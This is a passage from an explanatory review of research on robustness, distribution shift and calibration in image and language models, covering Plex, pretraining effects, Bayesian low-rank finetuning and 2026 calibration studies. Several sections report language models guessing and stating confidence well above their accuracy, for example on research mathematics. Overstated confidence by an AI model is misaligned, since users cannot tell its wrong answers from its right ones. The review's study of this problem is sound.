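They then pretrained a model on a different collection of about 15 million Flickr photos, without captions, and finetuned it on class names that a simple text search had found in the captions. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted data. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. Models trained on this collection were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet, with or without captions.

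Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training images. They ruled out the number of images as the cause because earlier experiments had shown that taking random subsets of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness. Their own experiments compare whole collections, which may differ in more than diversity, so the results are better evidence that the source of the images matters than that diversity is the reason.

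This finding splits Tran's position into two claims, because a larger pretraining set can add more of the same data or a broader mix. Plex compared pretraining on 300 million and 4 billion JFT images, but it measured only accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos, so the comparison does not help to separate the two effects.

### Extrapolation and bias

Pretraining helps with some distribution shifts and not others. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 pretrained models, all finetuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches of ImageNet classes, but none had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

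Their explanation distinguishes failures of extrapolation from failures due to bias. A model that learned to tell cats from dogs in daytime photos has to extrapolate to photos taken at night. Suppose instead that 90% of the cats in the training photos are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A model can learn to use the setting as a clue, and it will then do badly on photos where most cats are outdoors and most dogs are indoors. The training data already included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, so this failure comes from bias in the data rather than from having to extrapolate.

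Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a version of this claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that scores an input by a weighted sum of its features. If training by gradient descent starts from weights w_init and runs until the loss is as low as possible, the final weights are

ŵ = w_ref + proj⊥(w_init)

The first term depends only on the finetuning data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies along directions in which the finetuning data never vary.

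Suppose the features are the animal's shape, the setting and the darkness of the scene, and every finetuning photo has a darkness of 0. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so the weight on darkness never changes. In night photos, darkness is above 0, so that weight affects the score. If the weights started at random, the effect is arbitrary, but pretraining on photos taken at all hours may already have set the weight near zero. The setting does vary in the finetuning photos, so finetuning replaces any better weight that pretraining gave it.

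Real networks are not linear, and finetuning often stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so the theorem is only a guide to their behaviour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested it on altered versions of ImageNet. In two versions, the shifted data contained nothing new. Either a colour tint was no longer associated with certain classes as it had been in training, or the class frequencies changed. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to either shift. They had substantial effective robustness in two other versions, where the shifted photos either had a tint absent from training or were upside down.

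This account also fits the small gains on ImageNetV2, whose photos closely resemble ImageNet's and so require little extrapolation. CLIP did better there, but it wasn't finetuned on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues cite Andreassen and colleagues (2021), who found that effective robustness declines almost steadily during finetuning. If finetuning introduces the bias, a model that isn't finetuned can avoid it, but Plex's main tests all involve finetuning.

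A practical remedy is to finetune on fewer, more carefully chosen examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues finetuned a pretrained model to classify hair colour using just 64 examples, selected to remove the bias. It was more robust than a model finetuned on all of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photos. Pretraining could make up for the small set's lack of variety.

In the Plex paper, Tran and colleagues had been more hopeful about bias. They acknowledged theoretical work suggesting that larger models cannot fully solve the problem, but cited Tu and colleagues (2020), who found that large pretrained models can overcome misleading patterns if the training data include a few counterexamples, such as the outdoor cats. Tran and colleagues tested this on sentence pairs that share many words although neither sentence follows from the other, and on online comments that mention a religion, ethnicity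 or other identity, which a model may wrongly treat as a sign of toxicity. Larger text models made better predictions on both, and the Plex additions improved them further. Calibration did not improve consistently with size.

The two sets of results are compatible. All of Plex's text models had the same kind of pretraining, and the tests measured performance rather than effective robustness. Larger models may have done better on the misleading cases because they did better in general. A large network may also be able to learn more from rare counterexamples than the linear theory allows. Researchers would need to compare models that are equally accurate on ordinary data to tell these explanations apart.

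### Plex on retina scans

Plex's hardest test of unfamiliar images used retina scans, which look very little like web photos. The models had to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, first in scans from the population they were finetuned on and then in scans from another country, taken with different equipment. The table compares them with the best earlier results from ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch. ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, is about a tenth the size of JFT. The last column is the negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

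| Model | Accuracy, familiar population | Accuracy, other country | Negative log-likelihood, other country (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, from scratch | 91.6% | 87.6% | 0.92 |
| Single network, from scratch | 90.9% | 86.8% | 1.07 |
| Plain, pretrained on JFT | 88.7% | 85.5% | 0.49 |
| Plain, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 87.2% | 0.59 |
| Plex, pretrained on JFT | 90.0% | 88.8% | 0.45 |
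| Plex, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 88.4% | 0.44 |

On the familiar population, both networks trained from scratch were more accurate than every pretrained model. Tran and colleagues suggested that retina scans may be too different from web images for pretraining to provide useful assumptions. In the other country, Plex was the most accurate. Its JFT-pretrained version lost 1.2 points, while the ensemble lost 4.0.

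Tran and colleagues took this as evidence that pretraining improves generalization under this kind of shift. The accuracy figures only partly support that conclusion, because neither plain pretrained model matched the ensemble. The Plex additions raised the JFT model's accuracy in the other country by 3.3 points, and without them it would have had the lowest accuracy. The predicted probabilities support the conclusion more strongly. Even the plain JFT model had a negative log-likelihood of 0.49, about half the ensemble's, despite its lower accuracy. However, the pretrained models were Vision Transformers and the others were not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

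Other results in the paper suggest that the match between datasets matters. With only a few labelled examples per class, and averaged over nine datasets, models pretrained on ImageNet-21K consistently beat those pretrained on JFT in everything but calibration. Tran and colleagues suggested that ImageNet-21K was closer to the test data. When the models were finetuned on all of ImageNet, the JFT ones did better.

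Results were similarly split in active learning. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K worked better for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while pretraining on JFT worked better for Places365, whose scenes are unlike the contents of either pretraining set. A closely matched pretraining set may help more than a larger one, but if no close match is available, a larger, broader set may be the better choice.

### Deliberately altered inputs

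Deliberate attacks on images differ from natural distribution shift because the attacker can search for the change most likely to cause a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues tested attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. An ordinary network that classified 96.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly got none of the attacked ones right.

Training on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images somewhat. Using attacked images in pretraining as well raised accuracy under attack to 57.4%, with almost no further loss on clean images. Pretraining on clean images alone gave no substantial protection.

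## Do large models still need explicit uncertainty methods?

The plain image model with 22 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.01 on corrupted photos, and adding BatchEnsemble made it worse. If large models are already this well calibrated, special uncertainty methods may add little. Plex's results give less support for relying on size, because calibration was less closely related to pretraining performance than almost anything else the team measured.

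### Calibration in Plex

Tran and colleagues found that their additions cut average expected calibration error (ECE) roughly in half on three familiar image datasets. The errors were already below about 0.025, so the improvement was only about one percentage point. ECE also fell as the models grew, and models pretrained on JFT were consistently better calibrated than those pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

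On language tasks, the choice of method mattered more than size. The medium Plex model, with 250 million parameters, was on average better calibrated than the plain model with 880 million. A step up in size takes far more computation than Plex's additions, so here an explicit uncertainty method does better under Tran's equal-compute test.

The team also compared each model's loss on held-out pretraining data with its results on each type of test. Most results correlated closely with the loss, except ECE and calibration AUROC (the chance that a model gives more confidence to a random correct answer than to a random wrong one). Detection of unfamiliar classes, usually treated as an uncertainty task, had a correlation of 0.99 with predictive performance. A better classifier may therefore be most of what that task needs, while calibration needs separate attention.

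The largest Plex model had the best calibration AUROC on only four of six datasets. On CIFAR-10 it scored 89.2%, compared with 93.6% for the smallest model. Plex models classify more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the few mistakes that remain may be the hardest to recognize.

A clinic could use a model's confidence to decide which retina scans to send to a doctor. If it sends the least certain ones, accuracy on the rest should rise as it sends more. On scans from another country, accuracy rose only up to a point and then fell, for both Plex and the plain model. Both assigned too little confidence to some correct diagnoses and too much to some wrong ones. Plex's additions helped more on scans showing more severe disease than any in the training data. On those scans, accuracy averaged over all referral rates was 96.9% for Plex and 94.4% for the plain model.

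### Newer image models

Chuan Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the neural networks of their time were badly overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, including Tran, revisited the question in 2021 and found that recent image models were much better calibrated, especially those without convolutions (layers that slide small filters across an image), such as the Vision Transformer. Size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the improvement, so they concluded that architecture was a major factor. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) points out that such comparisons are difficult because architectures, training methods and test datasets had all changed between the two studies.

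Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image models with three newer ones and found the newer ones more accurate but underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a newer model, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 versus 0.038). Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, removing most of the problem on familiar data.

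The newer models' calibration improved under distribution shift. On ImageNetV2, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. This can happen when a model starts out underconfident. Suppose a model is 86% accurate on familiar photos, with an average confidence of 77%. On harder photos, its accuracy drops to 70% and its confidence to 69%, so the gap almost closes. If a researcher had first corrected its confidence on familiar photos to 86%, it might be 78% confident but only 70% accurate on the harder ones.

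Similarly, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer models, by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption. A team that expects distribution shift therefore can't assume that a correction fitted on familiar data is harmless.

Hekler and colleagues also finetuned the models on four biomedical datasets, where convolutional models were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. This reverses the pattern that Minderer and colleagues found on web photos. A hospital would have to measure calibration on its own images, because a model's size and ImageNet results would not be enough to predict it.

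### The Bayesian case

*Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) argues that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning. Tim Rudner, one of its 25 authors, also worked on Plex. The paper argues that epistemic uncertainty matters more for huge models because people use them on inputs far from the training data. In an example from the paper, two chatbots agreed that "osmium tetroxide" was the right name for a molecule that is actually sulfuric acid, one with 100% confidence and the other with 90%.

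The argument for explicit uncertainty methods is strongest where data are scarce, such as when a hospital finetunes a model on a few hundred records or each new label requires a costly experiment. Pretraining on billions of web images doesn't remove this scarcity, because the missing data are specific to the task.

Papamarkou and colleagues concede that uncertainty estimates should not reduce predictive performance or require more computation than ordinary prediction. Otherwise, they write, using that computation for a better model "might be a more prudent option". This is close to Tran's equal-compute argument. They also expect practical methods to combine a Bayesian treatment of one part of a network with ordinary training for the rest. Plex's text models, with their Gaussian process last layer, already fit that description.

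Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, raises a different concern. Kirsch, a co-author of Plex, accepts that uncertainty estimates generally improve with size but found that one common measure of epistemic uncertainty shrinks. The measure is the disagreement among the members of an ensemble:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

Here H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question ranges from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. Suppose two networks give "yes" a probability of 90% and two others give it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits.

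If we now pair each confident "yes" with a confident "no" and treat each pair as one model, both pairs predict 50%, so they don't disagree. The overall prediction has not changed, but someone who sees only the pairs would conclude that the question is a coin toss and that more data would not help.

Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging in size from one network to twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about unfamiliar images, and their disagreement became a slightly worse signal for detecting those images. In ensembles trained on handwritten digits, wider networks also disagreed less, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

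In 2020, Tran and his co-presenters described an ensemble as a single giant model. Kirsch hypothesizes the reverse, that a giant model may behave like an ensemble and average away its internal disagreements before they reach the output. This averaging could explain why larger models are better calibrated.

To test the idea, Kirsch picked ten different sub-networks from one wide network. The sub-networks recovered most of the missing disagreement, but they were worse than the wide network at detecting unfamiliar images. In the digit experiment, detection improved slightly as the networks widened. Lower disagreement therefore does not always make a model less useful. Kirsch presents the results as consistent with the hypothesis, not as proof of it. The concern matters most in active learning, where a researcher needs to know which uncertainties more data would resolve.

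### Bayesian low-rank finetuning

A full posterior over a large language model's weights is out of reach, so recent work applies Bayesian methods only to the weights that finetuning adds. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in W₀. Ordinary LoRA finds one value for each. A Bayesian version learns a distribution over B, A or both, and averages the model's predictions over several samples from it. One method, BLoB, gives every entry of A a mean and a spread:

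W = W₀ + B(M + S ∘ ε)

M holds the means, S holds the spreads, and ε is random noise drawn anew for each sample. Training maximizes the ELBO, as in Tran's early work with variational inference, but over less than 1% as many weights.

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) developed a more flexible version, with a distribution over both matrices, and tested it on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The table gives some of their ECE results. WinoGrande tests common sense and ARC-Challenge tests school science. The last column shows results on health questions after finetuning on elementary science questions. The Laplace method fits a normal distribution around the weights after ordinary finetuning.

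| Method | WinoGrande, small training set | ARC-Challenge | Health questions (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.308 | 0.261 | 0.342 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.128 | 0.046 | 0.174 |
| Laplace | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.176 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.129 |

Ordinary finetuning left the model severely overconfident, and every correction helped. Lin and colleagues finetuned and tested the model on six benchmarks, and Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE on only two of them. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had half the ECE of Bayesian-LoRA. But Bayesian-LoRA raised accuracy on the small WinoGrande set from 68.0% to 70.9%, which temperature scaling cannot do because it never changes which answer ranks first. Training took about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, and averaging four samples made each prediction take 2.8 times as long.

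*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) examines when such methods are worth the trouble. It found that finetuning hardly changes accuracy on several popular benchmarks, because the pretrained model can already answer the questions. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 91.8%. In such cases, a Bayesian method is mainly a compute-heavy way to correct confidence, and temperature scaling did about as well at every model size tested. Ordinary finetuned models were also better calibrated at larger sizes.

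With an eight-billion-parameter model and a small WinoGrande training set, the Bayesian methods produced better uncertainty estimates than ordinary finetuning, but the advantage disappeared as the set grew. Most of them also helped in active learning on a task that involved matching a plotted curve to its equation. When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images, most Bayesian methods were less certain about their mistakes, though temperature scaling was again competitive.

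These methods are better seen as examples of light extensions than as rivals to them because, like Plex, they keep a large pretrained model and add a small probabilistic part. They also resemble BatchEnsemble, which multiplies a shared matrix elementwise by a rank-one matrix, whereas LoRA adds a low-rank matrix. They use little extra memory, but most of them run the whole network once per sample, which can take a lot of computation. Tran's test would therefore also require a comparison with a larger model that uses the same computation.

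### Post-training and guessing

Comparing size with method is harder for chatbots because they go through post-training. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. A plausible reason is that the two stages reward different things. Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving each possible next word its true probability. Post-training on human preferences rewards answers that people like, and people may like a confident answer even when the confidence is unjustified.

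The strong link between pretraining loss and reliability in Plex therefore may not hold for chatbots. Plex's models were pretrained and then finetuned on labelled examples, with no stage that rewarded them for producing answers readers liked.

Studies of factual accuracy also disagree about the effect of model size. Jerry Wei and colleagues, including Tran, reported in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) that larger models were generally more factual in long answers. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same year that larger and more instructable models had become less reliable in some respects, particularly in that they more often gave a wrong answer where earlier models had avoided the question.

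Both can be right because the studies measured different things. Wei and colleagues split each answer into separate claims, checked them with a search engine, and combined two quantities:

precision = supported claims / all checked claims

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall measured against K, the number of supported facts a reader would want. If K is 64, an answer with 20 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones scores 0.47, and one with 50 supported and 5 unsupported scores 0.84. The second answer is equally precise and much more informative, but it contains more than twice as many unsupported claims.

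Zhou and colleagues instead sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 40, while a large one gets 65 right and 30 wrong and declines 5. The large model answers more questions correctly, and a slightly higher share of its attempted answers is right. But its user also gets ten more wrong answers, and will miss them unless the model's confidence gives some warning.

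In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of guessing partly to how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is worthwhile even with a 5% chance of being right. They proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 90%. This change requires no Bayesian methods or larger model, but the model must be able to estimate how likely it is to be right.

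### Measurements from 2026

Tests of 2026 models partly support the view that scale improves reliability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models to state their confidence in multiple-choice answers and found that calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort. But newer models were not always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, although it was consistently underconfident.

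Leading models can differ widely in calibration, so high general ability does not guarantee it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering AI agents, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but its answers were right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

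Overconfidence was far greater on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance on each. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by estimating 50% every time.

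The estimates were still useful for choosing problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. If this pattern holds for new problems, a simple correction fitted to past attempts could lower the estimates without changing their order. The exact figures are uncertain because the study has no data on problems the model gave a low chance, and several of the solved conjectures were closely related.

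For agents that carry out tasks, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over two years and found only small gains in reliability despite large gains in accuracy. They use the word differently from Plex. Their measures leave out accuracy, which counts heavily in Plex's score, and include consistency, meaning whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, consistency on that task is

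(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds on each task 80% of the time has the same accuracy but a consistency of only 0.36. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can't predict whether the second will succeed on a given run.

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but often less consistent. A user who chooses a larger model may therefore get better confidence estimates but less repeatable results. Running the agent several times and comparing the outcomes would reveal the inconsistency, but like an ensemble, it multiplies the compute needed.
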